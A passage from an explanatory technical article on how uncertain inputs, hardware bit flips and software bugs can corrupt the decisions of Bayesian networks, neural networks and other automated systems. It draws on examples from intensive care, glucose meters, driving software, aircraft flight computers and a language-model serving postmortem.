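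*Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) applied the method to a network that estimates the probability that an intensive-care patient on a ventilator has pneumonia. The network has 30 variables for each day. In the paper's example, doctors withhold treatment if the probability is below 0.12, treat at once if it is above 0.64, and gather more information in between. One patient's probability on the fourth day was 0.134, so the recommendation was to gather more information.

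The model used an estimate that 70% of patients with pneumonia have a raised white-cell count. If the true figure were below 67.6%, the recommendation for this patient would change to withholding treatment. Such an estimate could easily be wrong by a few percentage points.

In an ordinary Bayesian network, raising one probability moves the result in only one direction, so there is at most one point on each side of the probability's current value where the decision changes. In a network that covers several days, the same probability enters the calculation once for each day. The result can rise and fall as that probability changes, so a decision may hold at low and high values but not in between.

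Varying the probabilities in a model cannot reveal a missing dependence between two variables. Suppose test A is positive and a software fault copies its result into the field for test B. The copied result adds no information, so the true probability of disease remains 0.69, but a model that treats the tests as independent gives 0.90.

The model also has to account for informative gaps, such as the missing lactate tests. If clinicians skip test B for half of the patients without the disease but only a quarter of those with it, a missing result halves the odds of disease, which lowers its probability from 0.69 to 0.53 and the SDP from 0.62 to 0.52.

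### Removing an input for good

A hospital might want to stop using test B altogether. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Choi and Van den Broeck, 2018) describes classifier trimming, a method for selecting which inputs to keep within a budget and setting a new threshold so that the smaller classifier agrees with the original as often as possible.

With both tests and a threshold of 0.5, the clinic's classifier alerts only when both are positive. With test A alone, it makes the same decision as with both tests for 90% of patients. The decision stays the same for all of the 74% of patients with a negative test A, because they would get no alert whatever test B showed. Among the 26% with a positive test A, it stays the same for only 62%.

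Removing an input without adjusting the threshold can change many more decisions. Choi and Van den Broeck give the example of a three-question quiz that students pass if the probability that they know the subject is at least 0.07. About 32% of students pass. If the teacher keeps only the hardest question and the same threshold, everyone passes, so only 32% of the decisions match the original ones. With a threshold of 0.15, only students who answer that question correctly pass, and 75% of the decisions match.

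Keeping a less informative input can preserve more of a classifier's decisions. *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks* (Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2017) describes a hypothetical conference that judges papers by two reviews and an area chair's summary. The summary is the least informative about a paper's quality, but decisions based on it alone match the full classifier's for 92% of papers, compared with 90% for either review alone.

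Trimming preserves the original classifier's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. In one of Choi and Van den Broeck's data sets, the inputs chosen for agreement gave the same decision as the original classifier in 98.6% of test cases and the correct decision in 71.2%. Those chosen for accuracy gave the same decision in 94.5% and the correct one in 72.6%. In data on heart disease, the inputs chosen for agreement also gave more accurate decisions, at 85% compared with 79%. Both differences in accuracy seem to come from only a few test cases and could be due to chance.

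### The fewest changes that flip a decision

When nobody knows how likely the faults are, analysts can still calculate a decision's robustness, which is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to flip it. In the clinic, an alert based on two positive tests has a robustness of 1, because changing either result stops it. With two negative tests, the decision not to alert has a robustness of 2, because both results would have to change.

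Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, first turn a classifier into a logical formula, then calculate a decision's robustness, which is the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip it. In a small example, a classifier considers a patient susceptible to a disease because she is at least 55 and either has blood type A or is overweight. The program counts the changes needed to make each part of this reason false. For an "and", one false part is enough, so it takes the smaller count. For an "or", both parts must be false, so it adds the counts. The robustness is min(1, 1 + 1) = 1, because a change of age alone would flip the decision.

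They applied this to random forests trained on 19 public data sets. The average robustness was between 1.00 and 1.90, even though some classifiers had 20 or more inputs. For a thyroid classifier with 21 inputs it was 1.25, which means that at least three-quarters of the decisions examined could flip if a single input changed. This is a worst-case measure that allows the input to change to any other value, however unlikely, so a decision with a robustness of 1 can still be very unlikely to flip in practice.

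Two classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) trained two small neural networks to distinguish a handwritten 1 from a 2 in black-and-white images of 256 pixels. The first network was 98.2% accurate and the second 96.9%. Averaged over every possible image, flipping a decision took 11.77 changed pixels for the first network and 3.62 for the second.

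This comparison probably exaggerates the difference that matters, because nearly all possible images are meaningless patterns of dots. The averages for real test images were 4.47 and 2.61 pixels, though some digits that look clear to a person needed only one.

### How far exact methods reach

An SDP can be calculated by trying every combination of missing values, but thirty missing yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this work by stopping whenever the remaining inputs can no longer affect the decision. For example, if test B is negative and one of the weaker tests is still missing, the odds are 0.56. The weaker test could raise them to at most 0.84, which would not change the decision, so the program does not need to consider that test's two results separately.

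Chen and colleagues' method took 15.5 seconds on a network for a chess problem with 30 unknown inputs, while trying all 1.6 billion combinations did not finish within 20 minutes. They also tested artificial networks with 100 variables, 25 of them unknown inputs. Their method solved more than 70% of these within two hours, while trying every combination solved none.

No method is likely to be fast in every case. Calculating the SDP is NP-hard even when all the inputs are independent given the disease, so a method that was always fast would prove that P = NP, which most experts believe is false. For Bayesian networks in general, the problem belongs to a class that researchers consider even harder.

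Researchers often do the slow computation once, by converting the model into a circuit that makes later questions easy to answer. Choi and colleagues can then calculate the average SDP over all patients in time proportional to the size of the circuit, but the circuit can be enormous. For Ji and Darwiche's thyroid classifier, the conversion took about 37 minutes for each of three classes, after which finding all the shortest ways to flip a decision took about 0.2 seconds. Trimming also slows down quickly as the number of inputs grows. Choi and Van den Broeck's program took about 2 seconds with 13 inputs and 73 minutes with 19.

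Newer models called probabilistic circuits are built with structural constraints that allow exact answers in polynomial time, as *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) explains. For example, they can calculate the probability of a disease averaged over all possible values of the missing inputs, instead of filling the gaps with estimates. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), such models reconstructed recognisable images when 80% of the pixels were missing, even though they were trained on complete images.

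The SDP can still be hard to calculate, because it needs a separate comparison with the threshold for each combination of missing values. The constraints may also make it hard to represent the real relationships between inputs with a circuit of reasonable size. Leland and Choi (2025) study this kind of difficulty in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*.

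Exact methods still work only on networks much simpler than those that steer cars or robot arms. The digit classifiers of Shi and colleagues accept only black or white pixels, and their artificial neurons output only 0 or 1. The computer ran out of memory on even a single neuron with 256 inputs when its weights had five digits of precision. Shi and colleagues note that formal verification with logic solvers can handle larger networks. A solver can determine whether any change of a given size would flip a decision, but not how likely such a change is.

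For a larger model, an analyst can estimate the SDP by drawing plausible values for the missing inputs, running the classifier on each draw and counting how often the decision stays the same. With 1,000 draws and a true SDP of 0.62, the standard error is only about 0.015. Drawing realistic values is much harder, because for a failed camera it would require a good model of what the camera would have shown.

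Voting among classifiers can also guarantee individual decisions without analysing the model's internals. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, divide the inputs among several classifiers that vote. Suppose 25 classifiers use separate inputs and vote 20 to 5 for an answer. Five corrupted inputs can change at most five votes, so whatever the wrong values are, the result is at worst 15 to 10 and the decision stands. In a test on images of printed characters, the error rate was about 6% on clean data and could not exceed 10% on the same images with any five inputs corrupted.

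The classifiers can be of any type, including large neural networks, but each has to work reasonably well with only a small part of the data. The guarantee also holds only for a limited number of corrupted inputs. A dead pixel counts as one, but a dead camera corrupts every pixel at once and could change all 25 votes.

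## What does a hardware fault do inside a neural network?

A hardware fault can make a chip miscalculate even when the sensor readings it processes are accurate. A neural network may perform billions of multiplications and additions for each decision, and one wrong bit in any of them produces a wrong number. Most of these errors disappear before they reach the output. Whether an error reaches it depends on which bit changes, how long the change lasts and how many other numbers it affects.

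### Where bit flips come from

A memory cell stores a 0 or a 1 as a small electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits an atom in a chip can release enough charge to flip the bit, usually without damaging the cell. Running a chip at low voltage to save power makes such flips more likely, because less charge separates a 0 from a 1. Low voltage can also make circuits too slow to finish a calculation in time.

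Ageing and manufacturing defects affect the circuit itself. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists both as causes of wrong results and simulates faults that come and go with temperature, workload or power supply.

### What error-correcting memory can repair

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. A simple but wasteful version would store every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the memory holds 0100, and the hardware restores the 0 because three of the four bits are still 0. If two bits flip, the result, such as 0110, is equally close to 0000 and 1111, so the hardware can report an error but can't repair it. If three bits flip, the memory holds a value such as 0111, which the hardware would wrongly change to 1111.

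Real memory needs far fewer extra bits. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. After one flip, the word differs from the original pattern in one place and from any other valid pattern in at least three, so the hardware can restore the original. After two flips, it may differ from several valid patterns in two places, and the hardware cannot identify the original.

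Error-correcting memory protects data only while it is stored. If a multiplier produces a wrong result, the memory calculates check bits for that result and stores it as valid. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues exposed graphics chips to a neutron beam and found that error-correcting memory did not reduce the errors that changed a network's answer (*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022).

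### One flipped bit in the number 0.5

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign bit s, an 8-bit exponent E and a 23-bit fraction F:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F / 2^23)

For 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and F is 0. The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit flips.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
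| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.125 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 for every number with a magnitude below 2, which includes most values in a typical trained network. Flipping it to 1 makes the number enormous, infinite or invalid. For larger numbers the bit is 1, and flipping it to 0 brings them close to zero.

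### From a wrong number to a wrong class

Suppose this 0.5 is a value x inside a very small pedestrian detector, whose next layer calculates two scores:

pedestrian = ReLU(x + 0.1)

empty road = ReLU(0.9 − x)

ReLU is a common activation function (a simple operation applied to a layer's results) that replaces negative numbers with 0. The detector chooses the class with the higher score, here "pedestrian" by 0.6 to 0.4. The choice changes only if the pedestrian score, x, falls below 0.4.

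Flipping any of the 23 fraction bits raises x slightly but doesn't change the decision. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives "pedestrian" a score of 1.7 × 10^38. The other score becomes equally large and negative, and ReLU turns it into 0, so the detector still makes the right choice. Flipping the sign bit gives "pedestrian" a score of 0 and the other option 1.4, so the detector reports an empty road. Flipping any one of six of the eight exponent bits also makes it report an empty road, because x shrinks to 0.125 or less. The detector masks 25 of the 32 possible flips.

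In a large network, a fault that makes a value enormous is usually more dangerous than one that makes it too small. A layer may combine thousands of numbers, so losing one rarely matters, but a value of 10^38 outweighs all the others and may push up the score of any class. Several operations can still remove an error. ReLU removes it if the correct and the wrong value are both negative. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, discards a number that has become too small. Rounding removes tiny changes, and the final choice changes only if a different class ends up with the highest score.

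### Faults and ordinary mistakes in 30 image models

Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, measured masking in 30 image classifiers. They flipped one random bit in the output of one random layer and checked whether the predicted class changed. For each model, they did this 3,000 times with images it normally classified correctly and 3,000 times with images it normally misclassified.

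For correctly classified images, the flip changed the answer in 0.6% of trials with MobileNetV2, the most tolerant model, and 3.4% with VGG16, the least tolerant. If only the highest exponent bit mattered, the rate would be at most about 3%, so these results fit the arithmetic above.

The study also tested whether faults cause worse mistakes than the models make anyway. A mistake counted as safety-critical if a car would probably react wrongly to it, as when the model takes a bus for an albatross. Taking a bus for a cab did not count, because the car would brake for either. Among the answers that changed because of a fault, about 37% were safety-critical on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet, two sets of everyday images. These shares were 2.3 and 4.1 times those among the models' ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes tend to confuse similar things, while a bit flip can make a model confuse unrelated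 things, such as a man and a mushroom.

That comparison covers only cases in which the model made a mistake. ResNet50, a widely used model, misclassifies about 25% of the ImageNet pictures without any fault. If about 6% of those mistakes are safety-critical, as the averages imply, the model makes a critical mistake on 1.6% of all pictures. A random bit flip changes 1.7% of its correct answers, and if 26% of those changes are critical, the chance of a critical mistake from a flip is about 0.4%. So even if a bit flipped during every classification, the flips would cause fewer critical mistakes than the model's ordinary inaccuracy. The calculation is rough because it applies averages over many models to one of them.

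The comparison could differ for a much more accurate model or for lasting faults. Laskar and colleagues changed only temporary values, not the stored weights.

### How long the error lasts

A bit flip in a temporary value affects one inference (one run of the network on one input), while a flip in a stored weight affects every inference until someone reloads the model. The board that kept outputting "bird" ran one inference every 23 milliseconds. At that rate, a flipped weight would affect about 157,000 inferences an hour. It can also do more damage within each inference, because many image networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture.

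A reload doesn't fix a permanently stuck circuit, but the circuit doesn't always cause an error. A wire stuck at 1 has no effect when it should carry a 1, so the chip may calculate correctly with some inputs and wrongly with others.

In programmable chips, bit flips can also occur in the memory that defines the circuits. Brown (2026), in *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, found that 2.55% of random flips in this memory affected one design of an object detector. Building three copies of the circuit and voting on their outputs reduced that share by a factor of four to five.

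It can be hard to find where a lasting error is stored. In the proton tests of Memon and colleagues, all nine failures began under a 4-centimetre beam that also hit the memory chip and other parts of the board, and none began under a 2-centimetre beam centred on the main chip. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors began in the surrounding parts. Memon and colleagues conclude that recovery has to reach whichever part holds the corrupted state, so reloading the weights may not be enough.

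Short tests can miss lasting errors. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, on handwritten digits in a neutron beam. Accuracy stayed near 82% in runs of about 20 minutes, but dropped suddenly and sharply in two of six runs of about four hours. At a rate of two drops in roughly 24 hours, a 20-minute run would have about a 3% chance of catching one. The network was also still learning during the long runs, which may have spread the damage to more of its weights.

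### Number format, layer and model

The number format limits how large an error can become. The table shows the largest value that a single flip can produce from 0.5.

| Format | Largest value after one flip |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Standard 16-bit floating point | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, covering 0 to 2.55 in steps of 0.01 | 1.78 |

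Bfloat16 has the same 8-bit exponent as the 32-bit format but half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the highest exponent bit. In an 8-bit integer, a flip changes the value by at most about half the range.

Networks that use 8-bit integers can still give wrong answers. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) used a neutron beam to test a small Google AI chip that calculates with such integers. The chip ran vision transformers, which are image networks that compare every part of a picture with every other part. The 266 hours of irradiation correspond to about 29 million years of natural exposure in New York, based on the paper's figure for the beam's strength. The paper and ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* both give 258 billion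 years, but that appears to be the number of hours.

The main transformer layers had the highest error rate, but errors were more likely to change the predicted class when they occurred in the first step, which cuts the picture into squares and turns them into numbers. One plausible reason is that every later layer depends on those numbers.

Error rates also depended on the model's design, and size alone did not predict them. A transformer with 16 attention heads, the units that make the comparisons, produced errors about five times as often as one with eight. But among three versions of another design, the larger ones did no worse than the smallest. Fernandes Dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* how they redesigned and retrained an image classifier to tolerate faults, which cut its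 critical errors in a neutron beam by a factor of up to 100.

The effect of a fault also depends on the task. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, damaged the weights of YOLOP, a network that finds objects, drivable road and lane lines in a single pass. Lane line detection degraded most, while the network's confidence in the objects it detected fell less. Damaging a whole row of weights did more harm than damaging a single point, as expected, since it changes more values. Munir mostly added random noise to the weights instead of flipping bits, so the results are better evidence of which outputs are fragile than of how often a real fault would corrupt them.

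### Faulty chips in data centres

The best field evidence comes from companies that train large language models, because they run thousands of chips for months and can therefore count rare faults. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations during 35 million chip-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty graphics chips. That is one incident per 1.9 million chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip running continuously would average one incident in more than 200 years, while a cluster of 10,000 chips would average one every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

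Every incident was reproducible on the same chip, which suggests lasting damage rather than particle strikes. The damage could be hard to detect, as with one faulty chip that passed all its tests after a restart but showed the same fault a month later.

Many of these faults develop with use. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective chips, also at ByteDance. Tests before installation had caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year of service. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. The number of errors reported by error-correcting memory was unrelated to the wrong results, and clock speeds and temperatures looked normal.

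Whether a defective chip gave a wrong answer depended heavily on the calculation. When Zheng and colleagues reran the workload that had exposed each fault, some chips were wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. The team also tested four chips with faulty matrix multiplication in several number formats. All four were correct in both 16-bit formats and wrong in at least one of the 32-bit or 64-bit formats. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective chips, probably because the tests seldom used the combination of operation, format and values that triggers the fault.

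These rates would not apply to a car or a hospital computer, which uses different chips and runs them under lighter loads. But a chip in either one could plausibly develop the same kind of fault after passing its factory tests, and a periodic self-test with fixed inputs might miss it.

### Do single-bit tests resemble real faults?

Many fault-injection tools flip one bit in one number, as Laskar and colleagues did. Critics object that real chip faults rarely look like this, and the evidence from graphics chips largely supports this objection.

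In simulations by Tung and colleagues, about half of the corrupted values had become zero. Among the rest, bit flips were least common in the exponent, where they do the most damage. About 25,000 runs with silent corruption contained an average of 24,000 wrong values each. A single fault in the control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the chip's processing blocks.

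Modeling a fault as a random single-bit flip therefore overstates the size of each error and understates the number of errors. To see which matters more, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared injected faults with their 2022 beam tests. The object detector YOLOv3 made wrong detections 8.66 times as often in the beam as single-bit injection had predicted. When they injected more complex error patterns, taken from detailed simulations of the chip, the prediction came close to the measured rate.

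*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out that beam tests show little of how an error spreads inside the chip, so they cannot simply replace fault injection.

The single-bit model is more realistic for some other hardware. Tung and colleagues cite a study of ordinary processors in which 72% to 98% of corruptions involved one bit. Lei and colleagues found a single-bit memory fault that the error-correcting hardware missed. The model is also reasonable for a particle strike on a weight in unprotected memory. But the masking rates of 96% to 99% in the 30 image models are probably too high for faults in the calculating and control circuits of a graphics chip.

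### The Airbus A320 and solar radiation

A suspected bit flip in a flight computer led to urgent changes to thousands of airliners in November 2025. The Elevator Aileron Computer (ELAC), which runs conventional software and no neural network, helps control the surfaces that tilt and roll an Airbus A320. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched down. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigation record (NTSB Reports, 2025). The movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched between ELACs, according to a notice from the French investigation agency, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

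On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European regulator ordered immediate changes, which affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Most newer aircraft only had to return to the previous software version, but some older ones needed new hardware.

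The Sun's role is doubtful. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, states that solar radiation was elevated during the incident. But Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reports that University of Surrey researchers found normal radiation levels for that altitude and no significant solar event that day. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive constantly and could have flipped a bit even if solar radiation was normal.

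Investigators have not established that a bit flip was the cause. The US investigation was still open in May 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's emergency order in July, describes a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor and doesn't mention radiation.

If the cause was a bit flip, the software probably determined whether the flip did any harm, since reinstalling the earlier version was an accepted remedy. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that the update added a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check, though he calls this a guess. Daniels worked on the landing-gear software of the larger Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data so that it could detect and repair a corrupted copy.

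A neural network on an aircraft would be exposed to the same particles. SIDC's *Single event upset* cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, a network with 25 million 32-bit weights, which takes up 0.1 gigabytes, would have about six bits flipped an hour. About once every five hours, the flipped bit would be the highest exponent bit of a weight. Error-correcting memory would repair nearly all of these flips, because two would seldom land in the same word.

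## How do software faults corrupt decisions?

Software can turn correct sensor readings into wrong decisions even when the chip works perfectly. A bug is a mistake in a program or its settings, so it is present from installation, and the same circumstances will trigger it every time. Every machine that runs the program has the same bug.

### Why identical backups do not help

Redundant computers don't protect against a software bug they all share. Suppose three identical computers vote on whether a car should brake, and on any trip each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong answer because of a random hardware fault. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them are wrong together, which has a probability of about 3 in a million if the faults are independent. Now suppose the hardware is perfect, but a situation that triggers a bug occurs on 1 trip in 1,000. Because the computers run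 the same software, all three give the same wrong answer, so the probability of a wrong decision is 1 in 1,000, the same as with a single computer.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables several components that should back each other up. Software that checks itself has a similar weakness. Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024) warn in *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* that a component's self-diagnosis may suffer from the same faults as the component.

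### Wrong units and altered inputs

Some laboratories report lactate in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and others in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. If a sepsis model takes lactate in mmol/L and a software update switches one laboratory's results to mg/dL, a healthy patient's 1.0 becomes 9.0, which looks like severe illness. A check for impossible values would not catch the error, because some very ill patients do have a lactate of 9.0 mmol/L. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the model takes lactate in mg/dL, a worrying result of 4.0 mmol/L is read as 4.0 mg/dL, which is only 0.44 mmol/L and below the normal range.

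The same kind of fault can occur when software prepares images differently in training and in use. Some image libraries store each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and others in the reverse order. If the developers trained a detector with one order and the car uses the other, the network receives red brake lights as blue. The shapes are unchanged, so the detector may still find most cars, which makes the fault harder to notice. A test that uses the developers' image software would not reveal the fault. The hospital warning score VC-MAES probably had a milder mismatch when researchers changed how they filled its missing values.

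### The right reading for the wrong patient

A software fault can also put an accurate measurement in the wrong patient's record. *Nova Biomedical® Announces Global Medical Device Correction for StatStrip® Glucose Hospital Meter* (2026), a company announcement that the FDA posted in October, describes such a fault. When staff scan a patient's barcode, the previous patient's details may stay on the screen. If the user accepts them, the meter assigns the new result to the wrong patient. Nova began correcting the meter worldwide on 24 July.

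For example, a nurse tests patient A, whose glucose is 130 mg/dL, and then patient B, whose glucose is 210. Because of the bug, the meter puts B's result in A's record. This reading is falsely high for A, who seems to need two units of insulin under the simple dosing rule given earlier, with a target of 110 and a sensitivity of 50. That dose would lower A's true glucose to 30. B's record is missing the new result, so B may get no insulin.

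Software that calculates risk scores or insulin doses from these records would make the same mistake as a doctor reading them. A monitor that tracks averages would not detect the error, because both values are plausible and the ward's readings as a whole are unchanged.

Nova Biomedical's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2026), sent to customers in July, states that the fault affects all versions of the second-generation meter's software but not the glucose measurement. Nova described the observed rate as low and had no reports of serious harm. By early August it had received 24 reports of the fault, according to OSUWMC's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), a memo to staff at Ohio State University's medical centre. The true number could be much higher, because staff who accept the wrong name by mistake probably don't notice it and so can't report it.

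The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported that Nova still had no software update at the end of October, and that hospitals with another meter were supposed to stop using the affected one. Hospitals without one have to rely on staff to check the screen against the patient's identity after every scan.

Wrong results can remain in medical records after the software fault that caused them is fixed. The FDA's *Glucose and Glucose/Ketone Meter Correction* describes an earlier, separate bug in StatStrip meters, which Nova disclosed in November 2024. The meter could transmit wrong results if staff opened the screen of past results while it was still sending a new one. Nova updated the meters, and nobody reported an injury, but the notice states that finding and fixing the wrong results in hospital records is "likely not possible". A model trained on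 those records could learn from wrong values long after the repair.

### Data that arrives late

The 2024 bug appeared only when two activities overlapped. Timing can also cause problems when every value is correct. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a slow detector gives positions that are already out of date.

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) measured such delays in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. With recorded drives from nuScenes, Apollo's lidar detector took 116 milliseconds per scan on average, while a new scan arrived every 50 milliseconds. Apollo takes the newest scan and discards any others that are waiting, so it dropped 52.7% of the scans. The recordings supplied scans at twice Apollo's default rate, but the detector could handle only about 8.5 scans a second and would have fallen behind even at the default 10. The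 test computer had an ordinary graphics card, and faster hardware might keep up.

Processing time rose with the number of objects detected, so these systems are slowest on crowded streets, where delay is probably most dangerous.

In Pham and colleagues' tests on recorded data, dropped scans seemed to have a minor effect. They shifted the predicted final positions of moving objects by at most 0.34 metres on average, partly because no more than two scans in a row were missing.

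In a closed-loop simulation of Autoware, the car normally drove 60 metres and changed lanes in 30 seconds. After the researchers added four vehicles to the adjacent lane, the share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds to process rose from 13.8% to 23%. The detector was as accurate as before, but the car stopped and never completed the lane change, even when it was safe to do so.

Pham and colleagues traced a problem in Autoware, a self-driving software system, through several modules. If Autoware doesn't detect an object for more than a second, it deletes the object from its list. When it detects the object again, it treats it as new, with no past positions, and predicts its movement badly. The object then moves differently than predicted, so the car has to plan its route again. Repeated planning takes so much computing time that the car stays where it is.

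This explanation is plausible, but the added vehicles changed the traffic as well as the processing time. A run with the same vehicles and a faster computer would show how much of the problem came from delay.

### Signals out of step

Delay can do more damage when it affects only some signals. Shrestha and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder*, trained three neural networks to identify what is driving a car: a person, Tesla Autopilot, Cadillac Super Cruise or Openpilot, a system that owners can install themselves. An insurer or regulator could use such a classifier to check a car's own record of what was driving. Each network receives six continuous signals, such as speed and steering angle, and five on/off signals, such as the brake lights and indicators.

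The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the four classes. Each class's score combines the share of the network's reports of that class that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Without faults, the three networks scored between 0.90 and 0.93. The table gives the range of scores across the networks at the lowest and highest of five severity levels.

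| Injected fault | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory on/off signals, such as brake pressed but brake lights off | 0.90–0.91 | 0.90–0.91 |
| On/off signals delayed | 0.87–0.88 | 0.87–0.88 |
| On/off signals frozen or flipped | 0.89–0.90 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Noise and drift in continuous signals | 0.86–0.87 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Related continuous signals disturbed together | 0.80 | 0.78 |
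| Continuous signals shifted in time | 0.50–0.53 | 0.43–0.46 |

The networks probably recognise a driving system partly by when signals change relative to each other, such as how soon the car turns after the steering wheel does. Shifting some signals in time destroys this pattern but leaves every value plausible. Delays in the on/off signals mattered much less, perhaps because the speed data also shows braking.

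The mildest time shift caused nearly as much damage as the larger ones, so the study does not show how small a shift would be harmless. These classifiers also don't steer or brake, so a driving system might respond differently to the same fault.

Code that protects against late data can contain bugs too. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares the age of signals from the car's own perception with that of signals from an external source. When the perception signals were too old, the program kept them and deleted the external signals instead, a bug that was fixed by changing one variable name.

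### Bugs beneath the model

AI systems also depend on compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a chip, and on libraries of standard calculations. A bug in either can change a model's output even if the weights and the developers' own code are correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes such a case in its Claude language models.

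A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software then chooses among the likely ones. Anthropic calculated these probabilities in bfloat16, the 16-bit format described earlier, but the compiler ran some steps in 32 bits to save time. The most probable token could then differ between steps, and the software sometimes discarded it.

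As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010. In this range, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so the stored value is 0.4004. If a 32-bit step sets the cut-off at 0.4010 and another step compares the stored value with that cut-off, the software rejects the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a precision problem. They corrected the problem in August 2025 and removed the workaround, without knowing that it had also been hiding a different bug. This bug made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chip processed together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time, so the bug looked like a random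 fault even though the code had not changed.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. In one, a wrong server setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The service kept running throughout. Anthropic's usual tests missed the damage, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints from users were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The first bug appeared on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

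Like chatbots, robot controllers and hospital models rely on compilers and numerical libraries. An update to a compiler or library could change their decisions even if the models themselves stay the same.

### Injecting software faults

The most direct way to inject a software fault is to edit the code. A mutation tool makes a small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than" or deleting a check. Researchers can also restore a real bug by undoing its fix. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) borrows this practice from ROBUST, a collection of 221 bugs in seven robot systems. ROBUST keeps each bug in the version of the code just before its fix. The failures often involved several communicating components even when the fix changed only one file, so testing each component separately could miss them.

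Mutation tools, which make small edits to code, imitate slips better than misunderstandings. In the driving software that Chen, Huai and colleagues studied, 24% of the code changes corrected a call to another piece of code and 18% corrected an "if" condition. A mutation tool can produce similar mistakes, but it is much less likely to reproduce a planning method that ignores some traffic situation. Many mutations also have no effect because the test never runs the altered line.

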